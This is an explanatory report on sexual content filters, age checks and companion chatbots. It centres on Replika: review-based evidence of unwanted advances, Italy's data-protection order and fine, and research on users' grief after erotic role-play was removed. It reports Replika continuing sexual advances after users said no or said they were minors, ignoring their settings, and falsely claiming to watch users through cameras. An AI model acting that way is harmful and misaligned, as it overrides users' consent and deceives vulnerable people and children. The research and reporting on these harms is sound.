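# Sexual content filters and age checks on companion chatbots: effects on users and evidence that they leave

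## How companion chatbots, sexual content filters and age checks work

A companion chatbot is an AI character that people use for a continuing personal relationship, whether or not it was designed for one. Two well-known apps built for this purpose are Replika, launched in 2017, and Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022. Some users want friendship or somewhere to talk, while others want romance or erotic role-play (ERP), meaning sexual or romantic scenes that a user and a chatbot write together in text. Since 2023, companies and legislators have restricted romantic and sexual use by filtering messages, checking ages or removing features, as Replika did with ERP in February 2023. The restrictions are meant to protect people, especially minors, but they also interrupt relationships that some adults value and may push users towards apps with fewer limits.

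### Companion apps and general assistants

A dedicated companion chatbot runs on a large language model, the same kind of text-generating system that runs ChatGPT. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes three layers around the model. A persona definition sets the character's name and manner, and a memory store carries facts from one conversation to the next. The third layer is human-like cues, which at Character.AI included typing indicators, hesitations such as "um", and pauses that imitate a person composing a reply.

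Two US states have defined companion chatbots in law. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. New York's definition is narrower. The system must remember earlier sessions to personalise its replies, ask unprompted questions about feelings, and keep up a dialogue about the user's personal matters. Both laws exclude customer service bots and products marketed for efficiency or technical help. Rijo reads both laws as classifying a system by what it does rather than how it is marketed, though the exclusion for products marketed for efficiency does not fit that reading well.

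Much AI companionship happens on general assistants rather than dedicated companion apps. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI for social or emotional purposes. In the previous six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. When asked about their main chatbot, 54% said they used ChatGPT most and 1% said Character.AI. Some had customised their assistant, with 28% giving it instructions on how to treat them and 19% giving it a name. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analysed ChatGPT conversations and found that users treated the system as a companion in 14.2% of turns, an adviser in 47.6% and an assistant in 38.1%. The companion role grew over time. A rule written only for dedicated apps would therefore miss a good deal of companion use, and an update to a general assistant can disrupt relationships that its maker did not set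 out to offer.

### How common romantic and sexual use is

Published figures for American adults run from about 2% to 28%. Most of the spread comes from what the pollsters asked, and of whom.

At the low end, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. Four per cent used chatbots for companionship, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 3% used Character.AI. Pew did not ask about romance or sex. Rainie and Husser, three months later, classed 27% of internet-using adults as "companion users". The screening list, which appears in Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the illustrated report on the same survey, explains the gap: anyone who had used AI "to amuse or entertain themselves" qualified. Only 9% of the companion users had used AI for romantic chat, which works out at roughly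 2.4% of online adults. So one survey yields both a very wide number and a very narrow one. (Another 17% of companion users had role-played scenarios, and some of those may have been sexual.)

Surveys get higher figures when they ask whether people have *ever* done something. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) found that 35% of 1,000 US adults had tried a companion app, but 10% had used one exactly once and only 8% called themselves frequent users. Talker Research's *1 in 10 Americans have had a flirty conversation with AI* found that 11% of adults reported flirtatious or sexual chats with AI, including 27% of Gen Z and 2% of baby boomers. The 28% figure comes from a counselling practice's survey, reported in The Independent's *Nearly a third of Americans have had a 'romantic relationship'*. That survey asked about an "intimate or romantic relationship" with a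 chatbot. Its result is very hard to reconcile with Pew's 4% for companionship of any kind, so it would be a poor basis for policy.

Romantic and sexual use of chatbots is more common among young adults. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Fifteen per cent regularly chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner, and 13% often role-played romantically or sexually. The paper also cites a Gallup survey in which 10% of 18- to 28-year-olds used an AI girlfriend or boyfriend at least monthly. Overall, regular romantic or sexual use probably involves a few per cent of American adults and perhaps one in ten young adults, and many more have tried it.

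Chat logs don't depend on what people will admit to in a survey, but they count conversations rather than people, so a few heavy users can dominate them. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found that over a third of more than 500,000 public ChatGPT conversations involved generating fiction, including erotica, and that a small group of very active users produced much of that fiction.

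The amount of romantic or sexual role-play depends even more on the product. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in a study also called *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 US users of Character.AI, 237 of whom donated their chat histories. Only 11.8% of those surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 68.0% of the 4,664 donated sessions contained romantic or intimate role-play. For Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, romantic or sexual role-play made up less than 0.1% of about 4.5 million conversations sampled by the company, according to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025). Both figures are imperfect measures of demand. The Character.AI donors chose to take part, and the 68% includes romance with no sex in it. Claude's training discourages such role-play, so its figure reflects that restriction as well as what users wanted.

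Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, collected 5,504 posts from companion chatbot communities on Reddit and had three language models, each from a different company, classify each one. In 970 posts, the main subject was the writer's own relationship with a bot. Of these, 452 were about companionship, 445 about romance, and 73 (7.5%) about sex or erotic role-play.

This coding cannot show how large a part sex plays in companion use, because each post received only one topic, the dominant one. A post about a comforting companion with whom the writer also had erotic role-play counted as companionship. A complaint about a new sexual content filter could be coded as company policy, which was outside the 970. None of the 21 search terms was sexual (they were phrases such as "soulmate" and "my Replika"), some forums prohibit explicit material, and people may prefer not to discuss sex with strangers.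 Fabes concludes only that sex is rarely the main topic of users' posts, which is compatible with the 68% from Character.AI's logs.

### One message through a filter

A content filter is any part of the system that blocks, deletes, rewrites or refuses messages because of what they contain. Companies disclose little about how their systems work, and apps differ, so this section describes a general sequence. Suppose an adult writes to a companion, "I missed you today. Come and lie down next to me."

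A written policy comes before any software. It might allow kissing but nothing explicit, or allow explicit scenes only for adults, while barring all users from sexual scenes that involve a minor. Whether the software has made a mistake depends on the policy, so blocking a romantic message is correct if the policy forbids all romance.

When the message arrives, a classifier (a model, usually small, trained on labelled examples) gives it a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles forbidden material. If the score exceeds the company's threshold, the system can stop the message, send it to a more cautious model, or add an instruction to keep the reply mild. The invented message is affectionate and mentions lying down, so it would probably score somewhere in the middle, where problems arise.

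The message then reaches the language model. During training, developers reward replies that decline or deflect sexual requests, so the model tends to refuse them but does not always do so. *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o* (2024) reports tests in which researchers gave the model each sexual prompt 30 times. The model answered one explicit prompt in 16 of the 30 trials. It answered another 7 times when the prompt concerned a man and never when it concerned a woman. Newer models have since replaced that one, but the results show that a model trained to refuse can do so erratically and treat similar requests unequally.

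If the model answers, a second check scores how explicit the reply is, because an innocent message can draw an explicit response. If the score is too high, the system deletes the reply, shows a notice in its place, or substitutes something milder. To the user, a deleted reply looks like the company stepping in, while a trained refusal comes in the companion's own voice and can feel like the companion is rejecting them.

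How often a filter makes mistakes depends heavily on its threshold. **All figures in the following table are invented.** The example app generates 10,000 replies in a day, of which 500 are explicit and forbidden, 2,000 are affectionate and allowed, and 7,500 are about other things and never trigger the filter.

| Threshold (invented) | Forbidden replies blocked, of 500 | Affectionate replies blocked, of 2,000 | Share of all blocks that hit harmless text |
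|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (lenient) | 350 (70%) | 40 (2%) | 10% |
| 0.5 (stricter) | 475 (95%) | 400 (20%) | 46% |
| 0.3 (strictest) | 495 (99%) | 900 (45%) | 65% |

Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 125 more forbidden replies and blocks 360 more harmless ones, or about three harmless replies for each forbidden one. Lowering it again to 0.3 catches only 20 more and blocks another 500, or 25 for each. The last few forbidden replies are the hardest to catch without blocking harmless ones, because they look most like ordinary affection.

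The filter's errors also affect some users more than others. If the errors are independent, someone who receives ten affectionate replies in an evening has an 18% chance of losing at least one at the lenient setting (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and an 89% chance at the stricter one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A user who asks for recipes doesn't notice these errors. A better classifier would improve every row of the table, but the company would still have to choose a threshold.

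Character.AI users describe both kinds of failure. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined Reddit discussions in which a small group objected that characters steered them into unwanted sexual scenes, while complaints about too little sexual content were far more common. Complaint numbers do not measure how often the filter made errors, because some of the users who wanted more sexual content had run into the policy working as written.

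### Age checks and their two errors

Many policies set different rules for adults and minors, so the company has to decide which users are adults. Age assurance is any method of doing this, and its result in effect determines which filter a user gets. An age gate is a rule that opens a feature only to users whom age assurance has classed as adults.

Self-declaration, in which the user ticks a box or enters a birth date, needs the least data. It rarely shuts out adults, and it stops only minors who answer truthfully. NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) argued that for chatbots a tick-box "won't do". App store ratings offer weak additional protection. Rijo cites an analysis by the ad quality firm Deepsee.io in which 60% of 4,346 companion apps had store ratings that left them open to minors. These ratings also depend on what developers declare.

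Age prediction estimates age from account data and behaviour, such as what a user writes or searches for, without asking for a document. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) call it age inference in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*. They note that it adds no extra step for the user and can run continuously, so it may detect when a child takes over an adult's account. However, it works poorly on new accounts, which have little history, and it gives companies a reason to collect and keep more data. They found no clear evidence on how accurate it is, and think it unlikely to distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old.

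Age verification relies on something outside the account. An identity document gives high assurance, but the checker usually learns much more than the user's age and often receives a photograph. A bank or government agency that already knows the person can confirm their age instead. A face scan needs no document but is much less exact, so Lueks and colleagues treat it as a separate category. They cite 2024 tests by the US standards agency NIST in which even the best algorithms misjudged teenagers' ages by three to five years on average. Privacy is a particular worry for companion apps because an identity document may be stored with a record of the user's intimate conversations. NYU Stern pointed out that smaller firms have weaker incentives than OpenAI to protect such data and are more tempted to sell it.

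Every age-check method can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor. As with the content filter, reducing one error tends to increase the other. In another invented example, 10,000 of 100,000 accounts belong to minors. A system that misses 10% of the minors and misjudges 5% of the adults lets 1,000 minors through and restricts 4,500 adults. If a stricter version misses only 5% of the minors but misjudges 12% of the adults, it lets 500 minors through and restricts 10,800 adults. The restricted accounts would then include more adults than minors (10,800 against 9,500), because adults hold 90% of all accounts.

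An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor has reason to complain and can often appeal by showing a document, while a minor who has gained access has no reason to report it. Companies will therefore tend to hear about the first error and not the second, regardless of which is more common.

Some adults never appeal because they have no suitable document or will not hand one over. Lueks and colleagues cite a poll in which 78% of adults in Britain agreed that pornography sites should check ages, and another in which only 37% of respondents would show proof of age to use social media and 19% to use a dating app. An adult who refuses has not technically been misclassified, but the result for them is the same as if they had been.

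### Three grades of evidence that users leave

These users may put up with the restriction, stop using companions, or move to another app (migration). The evidence for claims about migration varies widely in strength.

The weakest evidence that users leave is a stated intention to do so, in a forum post or an answer to a pollster. It can show that people are angry and why, but not that anyone left. Announcing a departure is easy, and the most upset users are the most likely to do it. Lueks and colleagues warn that survey answers about age checks may not match what people later do. Surveys could overstate or understate departures. For example, people who say they would never upload a document may do so when the alternative is losing a companion.

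A report from someone who has already left is better evidence, and it often names the new app and the reason for moving. A handful of credible reports is enough to establish that migration happens, and such reports are the best source on motive. Researchers can't use them to estimate how many people moved unless they began with a sample of all affected users, including those who stayed and those who gave up. Forum posts don't provide such a sample. Fabes, for instance, has a coding category for "comparison/migration", but it counts posts on the subject, and someone who posts a comparison of two apps may never switch.

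Users can join one service without leaving another. In Rainie and Husser's survey, 47% of companion users regularly used two or more chatbots or personalities, a count that would include people using two characters on one app. A report that someone switched services is therefore more useful if it includes whether they stopped using the old account, and for how long.

Measured traffic, the highest of the three grades, covers visits, downloads, active users or spending before and after a restriction. It records what people do, including those who never post, and can show the timing and scale of a change. But the totals don't identify individuals, so if a filtered app loses 100,000 users in a month and an unfiltered one gains 100,000, they may be different people. A marketing campaign, a new model or a school holiday could also produce either change. The evidence that the restriction caused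 the shift is much stronger when the shift follows it closely and does not appear in a comparable place or app that had no restriction.

Growth in spending on companion apps is easy to mistake for migration from filtered apps. According to Rijo, consumers spent $82 million on the whole category in the first half of 2025. A year later, they spent $162.8 million on the romantic and adult segment alone, across 214 apps. Users leaving filtered apps could have contributed to that, but so could newcomers who had never used a filtered app, or existing customers who spent more. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to follow the same people across every app they use, from before a restriction until well after it.

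## Unwanted sexual messages on Replika and the Italian order of 2023

Some Replika users received sexual content they did not want. The fullest record of their complaints comes from app store reviews. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the US Google Play store, written between September 2017 and October 2023.

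The researchers first dropped 51,730 reviews for being very short or very long, then used a sentiment classifier to keep only the negative ones. That left 35,105, too many to read. They gave GPT-3.5 a definition of online sexual harassment (roughly, unwelcome sexual behaviour on a digital platform that leaves someone feeling offended, humiliated or intimidated) and used it to flag reviews complaining of such behaviour by Replika. Two people read the 1,040 flagged reviews and kept 800, rejecting the rest as mistakes. Apart from a test set of 500, they did not read the reviews that the model did not flag, so they may have missed some complaints.

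### What the reviewers described

The researchers sorted the 800 reviews by what had happened. One review could fall into several categories.

| What the review described | Reviews | Share of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment, with too little detail to classify further | 317 | 39.6% |
| Advances that continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for the user's photos | 106 | 13.2% |
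| Sexual or romantic openings followed by a subscription offer | 93 | 11.6% |
| Settings, downvotes or stop commands that did not work | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 2.9% |

The most common specific complaint was that the chatbot's advances continued after users said no or mentioned that they had a partner. Replika offered controls, including a choice of relationship such as friend, mentor or sibling, but some people who had paid for a non-romantic setting still received advances. So did people who had repeatedly downvoted them. Even some users who had chosen a romantic partner found the chatbot far more aggressive than they wanted. Much of the trouble was therefore about consent, whether or not the user welcomed romance.

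Luka, the San Francisco company that makes Replika, marketed it as "a companion who cares" and listed it under health and fitness in the app stores. In 39 reviews, users said they had wanted a friend or a kind of therapist and were disappointed, and in 24 they said that the chatbot's sexual behaviour had got in the way of support. One reviewer had installed the app to vent about anxiety and described being traumatised by it. Another reported panic attacks and sleepless nights. Those numbers are small, but these users were already in distress when they started using the app, and some had nobody else to talk to.

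One user wanted to discuss a sexual difficulty but couldn't mention it without paying, apparently because a crude keyword filter reserved the subject for subscribers. The free version could therefore send people sexual messages they hadn't asked for while preventing them from raising a sexual problem of their own.

Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors, including one who claimed to be in elementary school. Another wrote that the chatbot kept sexualising them in role-play after they said they were underage. Nobody can check these ages, and the store does not ask reviewers to state one, so the figure does not show how many minors used Replika. A larger category of 111 reviews, on "privacy and inappropriate behaviour for minors", combines adults' worries about children with users' alarm when the chatbot falsely claimed to be watching them through their cameras.

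### What negative reviews can establish

The 800 complaints are about 0.5% of all the reviews collected. Even in the worst month, December 2022, they made up only 2.97% of reviews. (The paper gives the date as December 2023, but its data end two months earlier.) These figures don't support the researchers' summary that users "frequently" experience unsolicited advances. As with forum posts, though, the share of reviews is a poor guide to the share of users affected.

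The sample also leaves out anyone who enjoyed the advances or shrugged them off, because the researchers kept only negative reviews. They acknowledge that bad experiences may be over-represented. The reviews are short and come without the writer's age, sex or background, so it is impossible to tell whether women or teenagers fared worse than other users. But hundreds of people described much the same behaviour, and it is hard to see why they would all have invented it, so the reviews do establish that the problem was real and recurrent.

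Complaints about unwanted sexual messages surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars gained the ability to send selfies, although at first only female avatars sent erotic ones. Complaints peaked in December, when male avatars began sending erotic selfies too, and fell sharply after Luka restricted sexual content in February 2023. Given this timing, product features probably caused many of the unwanted messages, and the restriction probably stopped many of them. However, press coverage of the problem began in the same period and may have prompted some reviews. Complaints were also measured as a share of all reviews, so a wave of complaints about something else, such as the restriction itself, would have lowered that share.

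### Sex behind a subscription

Many reviewers thought the chatbot behaved this way to make money from them. In the 93 reviews about marketing, users described a flirtatious opening or a blurred, apparently sexual image, followed by an offer to continue for a fee. One said the offer came at the seventh message. Others mentioned prices of $100 or $110.

There is good evidence that Luka sold sexual content. In May 2023 the company wrote to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that it had put all adult content behind a paywall, out of minors' reach. The Garante's final decision on the company, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), summarises the letter. Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns* listed sexting among the features of a paid subscription, along with voice calls and customisable avatars, and the technology site Futurism called it one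 of the subscription's key advertising points. Namvarpour and colleagues also found advertisements from summer 2024 that promoted flirting, role-play and provocative selfies, with Replika named as the payer in Facebook's public ad library. These ran more than a year after the events at issue, so they are better evidence of Luka's later marketing than of its conduct in 2022.

It is unclear how much of Replika's revenue came from sexual content. Cyprus Mail's *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* (2023), a Reuters story, put revenue from bonus features at around $2 million a month, but it gave only voice chat as an example of these features and no figure for sexual content.

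There is weaker evidence that Luka intended the chatbot to proposition people who had asked for a friend. Someone had to build the blurred image and the payment prompt, so those were deliberate, but the advances in conversation could have come from the user feedback on which Luka had fine-tuned its model. Namvarpour and colleagues point out that feedback from one dominant group of users, in Replika's case young men, can produce a chatbot that suits others badly. Both explanations could be true, since a company that earned money from sexual content would have had less reason to quickly correct a model that drifted towards it.

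### What the Italian authority ordered

The Garante's president issued its first order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), under an urgent procedure after news outlets reported tests of Replika. The Garante noted that app store reviewers had also complained of inappropriate sexual content.

The order's main findings concerned minors. Replika asked for only a name, email address and gender at registration and did not check age. Users who told the chatbot they were underage were not blocked, and its replies could be wholly unsuitable for a child. Luka's age rules were also inconsistent. The app stores rated Replika for users over 17, while its terms of service barred only children under 13 and let older teenagers join with a parent's permission.

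The authority had a weaker argument for its concern about vulnerable adults. Luka advertised Replika as a way to improve mood, calm anxiety and even help users look for love. The authority reasoned that a product designed to affect people's moods could increase the risks for those who were emotionally fragile. That is plausible and consistent with the reviews from people seeking support, but the order contains no separate evidence of harm to adults.

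The authority based its order on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The GDPR requires a company to have a lawful basis for handling personal data, and Luka's privacy policy did not make clear what its basis was. The authority held that a contract with the user could not be the basis for handling children's data, because minors in Italy cannot enter into a contract of this kind.

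The authority therefore ordered Luka to immediately stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it, so the order in effect closed Replika in Italy, and Luka blocked the app and the website there. The company had 20 days to report what it had done to comply. The authority warned of criminal penalties for disobeying the order and of fines under the GDPR. The Macedonian newspaper Sloboden Pečat's *Italy has banned an American AI company from collecting personal data* gave the maximum fine as €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

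**The order did not require Luka to remove sexual content for adults**, in Italy or anywhere else. Its objection to sexual replies was that they reached children and vulnerable people. Nor did such a demand appear in June 2023, when the authority agreed to suspend the ban on six conditions. As the Garante later listed them, Luka had to:

- show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they registered;
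- put an age gate on every registration page;
- impose a waiting period so that a minor whom the system had refused could not simply enter a new birth date;
- give users an easy way to exercise their data rights;
- submit a plan for keeping under-18s out;
- submit a plan for letting users flag inappropriate replies, so that the chatbot would not repeat them.

Only the last of the six conditions concerns what the chatbot says, and it leaves the judgement to the user. None of them prevented an adult who wanted erotic role-play from having it.

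Luka went further than this. On 31 March 2023 it told the authority that it had limited sexual conversations to people who were already active users on 1 February. Italy was already cut off by then, so the limit could only affect users in other countries. In June Luka offered to relaunch in Italy with a free version and a paid romantic version, neither with sexual content. Officials may have pressed for this at a hearing on 31 May, but the authority's published decision does not include what they said there. Namvarpour and colleagues describe Luka's removal of erotic role-play in February as a response to the Italian order. The dates fit, and the order may well have prompted the removal, but Luka could have complied without removing erotic role-play.

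There is still a case for Luka's decision to remove sexual content. An age check does nothing for an adult who wants a platonic friend and keeps receiving advances, and a flagging tool helps only after the first unwanted message. Replika's users already had settings, downvotes and stop commands, and for some of them none of these worked. If a company cannot make its chatbot stop when users refuse, removing sexual content altogether is the surest way to protect them. Namvarpour and colleagues prefer to repair the controls so that the chatbot obtains consent before the conversation turns sexual, remembers the limits a user has set, and always stops at an agreed word. This would leave sexual content available to adults who want it, but the researchers did not test whether a companion chatbot can follow such rules reliably.

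### The €5 million fine and the appeal

The Garante reached its final decision on 10 April 2025 and announced a fine of €5 million in a press release on 19 May. The decision concerned Replika as it stood on 2 February 2023. The Garante found that, on that date, Luka had not identified a legal basis for each use of people's data, its privacy policy was incomplete and partly misleading, and it had no working age check.

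Luka claimed that its mobile app had already shut out under-18s before the order. The authority rejected this claim, and Luka did not respond when it received formal notice of the charges in February 2024. The authority reasoned that because Luka said Replika was for adults only, any data it gathered from children was more than the service needed. It cited sexual replies as one of the dangers to which the lack of an age check exposed children. The infringements did not include offering sexual content to adults.

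By then Luka had introduced an age gate, but it relied on users to state their own age, with a 24-hour wait after a refusal. The authority's technicians found that minors could still get past it, and that the system asked users to confirm their age again only if they stated unambiguously that they were under 18. The authority gave Luka 30 days to correct these faults and the remaining ones in its privacy policy, and opened a separate inquiry into the data behind Replika's language model. In July 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* bulletin, the authority fined Character.AI's operator €158,000 for faults that again included its age checks.

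The €5 million fine on Luka is not final. The authority's pages for the decision and the press release both carry a note that an appeal is pending. The public text of the decision blanks out the passages on the fine, so outsiders cannot see how the authority arrived at the amount. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that a Rome court annulled the same authority's €15 million fine on OpenAI in March 2026, almost entirely on one procedural point, with implications for how European regulators handle cross-border cases. Luka raised its own cross-border objection during the investigation, claiming an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch regulator in charge. The Italian authority dismissed the claim because Luka had neither named a Dutch company nor supplied documents showing that one existed.

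## Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023

In the first days of February 2023, Replika users found that their companions would no longer take part in erotic role-play. Luka had removed it worldwide without telling users, in the same week as the Italian order. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* found no announcement or patch notes about the change. Shortly before, Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder and chief executive, had posted an update that described only technical improvements to Replika's language model.

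### From the first refusals to the March reversal

After the removal, Replika answered sexual messages with stock phrases. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, a Harvard Business School working paper by De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), gives a blunt example, "let's change the subject". Tong's March 2023 Reuters story, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, quotes a softer one, "Let's do something we're both comfortable with", which makes a company rule sound like the companion's own discomfort.

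Tong interviewed Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker who had used Replika for three years and had "married" his companion, Lily Rose, in the app. He called Lily Rose "a shell of her former self". He said the worst part was the isolation, because he didn't know how to tell anyone around him that he was grieving. The companion's old manner occasionally returned and then vanished again, which he attributed to code updates. He may well have been right, since Luka adjusted the filter in mid-February and a company representative told PC Gamer that it had found and fixed several bugs. Some users also complained that ordinary conversation had got worse.

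On Reddit, users wrote farewells to their companions, which they accused Luka of having "lobotomized". A moderator of one Replika forum shared suicide prevention resources. This is good evidence that the moderator took the posts seriously, but it does not show how many users were in danger.

Kuyda described the removal as a safety measure. She told the news site Vice on 17 February that it was hard to make unfiltered models safe for everyone, and she told Tong that Luka meant to allow nothing beyond "PG-13 romance". She denied that the Italian order or pressure from investors played any part. De Freitas and colleagues treat the removal as a response to the order, and the dates make pure coincidence unlikely. Earlier complaints about unwanted advances lend the safety argument some support, but it does not explain why Luka gave no warning.

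Kuyda also said that Luka had "never promised any adult content" and that users had, on their own, started having conversations the app was not built for. But PC Gamer's reporter had seen Replika advertisements in late 2022 that offered "NSFW pics" and "hot roleplay". Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that the company had embraced sexual content once it realised that doing so could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed Rodichev's account but acknowledged that Luka had briefly advertised "NSFW" pictures.

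Luka at first insisted it would not reverse the change. On 24 March, seven weeks after the removal, it let everyone who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version of their companion, including erotic role-play. Kuyda said the only way to make up for users' loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

A cut-off by joining date does little to protect minors, since a 16-year-old who had joined in January could get erotic role-play back unless Luka's age checks caught them. It also excluded adults who joined in March. The rule makes more sense as a way to repair users' relationships with their chatbots, which Luka had already disrupted.

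It is less clear what Replika permits in late 2026. Luka advertised flirting and role-play in summer 2024, which would make little sense if only people who had joined before February 2023 could use them, so it had probably reopened at least some romantic or sexual content to new subscribers by then. The advertisements do not show how explicit conversations can now be. The app's status in Italy is also uncertain. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, a Harvard Gazette article, reports that the ban there remains in place, although the Garante agreed in June 2023 to suspend it if Luka met certain conditions.

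### How attached Replika's users were

Julian De Freitas, who teaches business administration at Harvard, and three colleagues used the removal to study how people relate to companion chatbots. The first two of the five main studies in their working paper measured how attached users were. This matters because people would probably not grieve over a change to a product they merely liked.

In the first study, 101 Replika users rated their relationships with the chatbot and with other people and things, including a close family member, a close friend, colleagues, apps and brands. They scored how satisfied and supported they felt, and showed how close they felt by choosing among seven pairs of circles, from barely touching to almost completely overlapping. On all three measures, they rated Replika above a close friend and everything else except the close family member.

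Those users were unusual. The researchers recruited them from Replika's online communities, and 37% regarded their companion as a partner. They felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, and the researchers suggest that they may be more reclusive than most people. A high rating for Replika could therefore reflect distant friendships as much as a strong bond with the chatbot. The researchers also tried matching the sample's demographics to those of another study, but that cannot correct for how devoted members of Replika forums tend to be.

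For the second study, Kuyda helped the researchers post a survey on Replika's official Reddit forum and Discord channel, and 120 users took part. Their average age was 51.5, and 49% saw their companion as a partner. Each imagined losing seven things for good: their Replika, a pet, a car, and their favourite app, brand, game character and voice assistant. They then rated on 100-point scales how disappointed they would be and how much they would mourn. The mourning score combined their agreement that they would mourn the loss and that life would have less meaning.

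Users' ratings of how much they would mourn losing Replika averaged 64, below a pet (75) but above everything else on the list, including a favourite brand (47). They expected to be about as disappointed at losing Replika (75) as at losing a favourite app, but to mourn it more. This is some of the better evidence that the bond differs from ordinary attachment to a product. However, participants were predicting their feelings, and they were imagining that the companion had disappeared altogether, whereas in February 2023 it was still there, with the same name and face.

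### What users posted before and after the removal

The third study looked at reactions to the actual removal. The researchers downloaded all archived posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit forums with "replika" in their names, which came to 12,793 posts by 3,784 users. One language model classified each post as positive, negative or neutral, and another assigned it an emotion such as joy, anger or sadness. They treated 3 February as the date of the removal.

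| Average posts per day | 1 January to 2 February | 3 to 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts | 23 (25%) | 141 (38%) |
| Positive posts | 24 (26%) | 60 (16%) |

The number of negative posts per day rose sixfold, but much of the increase came from people posting more. If the share of negative posts had stayed at its January level, 374 posts a day would have included about 92 negative ones. The actual number was 141. The extra posting was probably itself a reaction to the removal, so the sixfold rise is still relevant, but it combines users' mood with the volume of posting. The change in the share of negative posts is a better guide to mood.

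The researchers compared this change with two others. The average daily negative share rose by 11 percentage points after 3 February 2023, but fell by 1 point over the same dates in 2022. It also fell by 4 points after a later update, Ask Replika, was released on 15 June 2023. These comparisons make it very unlikely that the time of year, or a habit of complaining about every update, explains the reaction. They cannot show whether people were upset about losing an individual or an app feature they valued. Testing that would have required an update that removed some other popular feature.

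Sadness became the most common emotion, at 43 posts a day, but its lead over surprise, fear and anger was not statistically significant. The number of posts the model labelled "joyful" also rose. The researchers found that these were mostly jokes, irony, nostalgia, declarations of loyalty and tips for getting round the filter, along with some plain errors by the model.

They also read 100 of the posts labelled as sad. Only 65 explicitly expressed sadness, so the emotion counts are rough. Sixty connected the sadness to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described it as the loss of their Replika. The hand-coding is more informative than the counts because it shows that people who wrote about sadness nearly always attributed it to what had happened to their companion.

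Evidence of harm to mental health is weaker. De Freitas and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I want to die" and "I feel alone", and found them in 4 posts before the removal (0.13% of all posts) and 63 after it (0.65%). They also read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression. Of these, 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, and 32 of the 34 blamed changes in the user's Replika. They call this a substantial impact on mental health, which is too strong for 63 posts out of 9,721. A phrase search cannot distinguish someone who is exaggerating when they write "I want to die" from someone in real danger, and it misses anyone who suffered but did not post.

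A later version of the research appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026. According to Boles, it covers 54,861 posts from Replika and ChatGPT forums in the 30 days before and after two updates: Replika's removal of erotic role-play and OpenAI's move in August 2025 to GPT-5, which users found colder. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum.

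The Replika figure after the removal matches the one in the working paper, but the figure before the removal is about half as high (13% compared with 25%). Having three fewer days of posts is unlikely to explain that difference. The team may have used a different classifier or selected posts differently. The direction of the change is clear, but its estimated size ranges from about 11 to 25 points depending on the version.

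The journal version also reports that about 20% of Replika posts expressing attachment-related loss mentioned mental health, using words such as "depressed" or "suicide". This figure is not directly comparable with the working paper's 0.65%, which is a share of all posts. De Freitas told Boles that the study captures markers in language and makes no clinical assessments, and that he expects people who post on Reddit to react more strongly than average. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a 2026 systematic review of research on changed or lost companions, also concludes that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependency on a companion as a clinical disorder.

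In the working paper's data, the share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level for almost a month, except on 25 February. Those data end on 28 February, and the journal version's 30-day period ends in early March. Both end before ERP was restored on 24 March, so the posts cannot show whether restoring it made anyone feel better.

### Experiments with imagined updates

The other two main studies were experiments, which can show cause and effect, unlike analyses of posts. In both, companion app users imagined that the company had updated their app. The researchers randomly assigned each person an update to read about. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn, how much they would consider the companion a different individual, and how much less they would value it.

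The first experiment had 320 participants. Some read that their companion had become cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together, while the rest read that nothing had changed. Half of each group also read that users could go back to the version before the update, as Luka had eventually allowed. In the second experiment, with 302 participants, two of the three groups read about an improvement. One group read that the companion had become better at understanding language. The other read that it could now talk to more than 8,000 other users at once and was deeply in love with more than 600 of them, an idea the researchers took from the film *Her*.

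| Imagined update | Average mourning (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| No change | 8 |
| No change, old version available | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 |
| Companion turns cold, old version available | 39 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| No change | 14 |
| Better understanding of language | 21 |
| Loves hundreds of other users | 40 |

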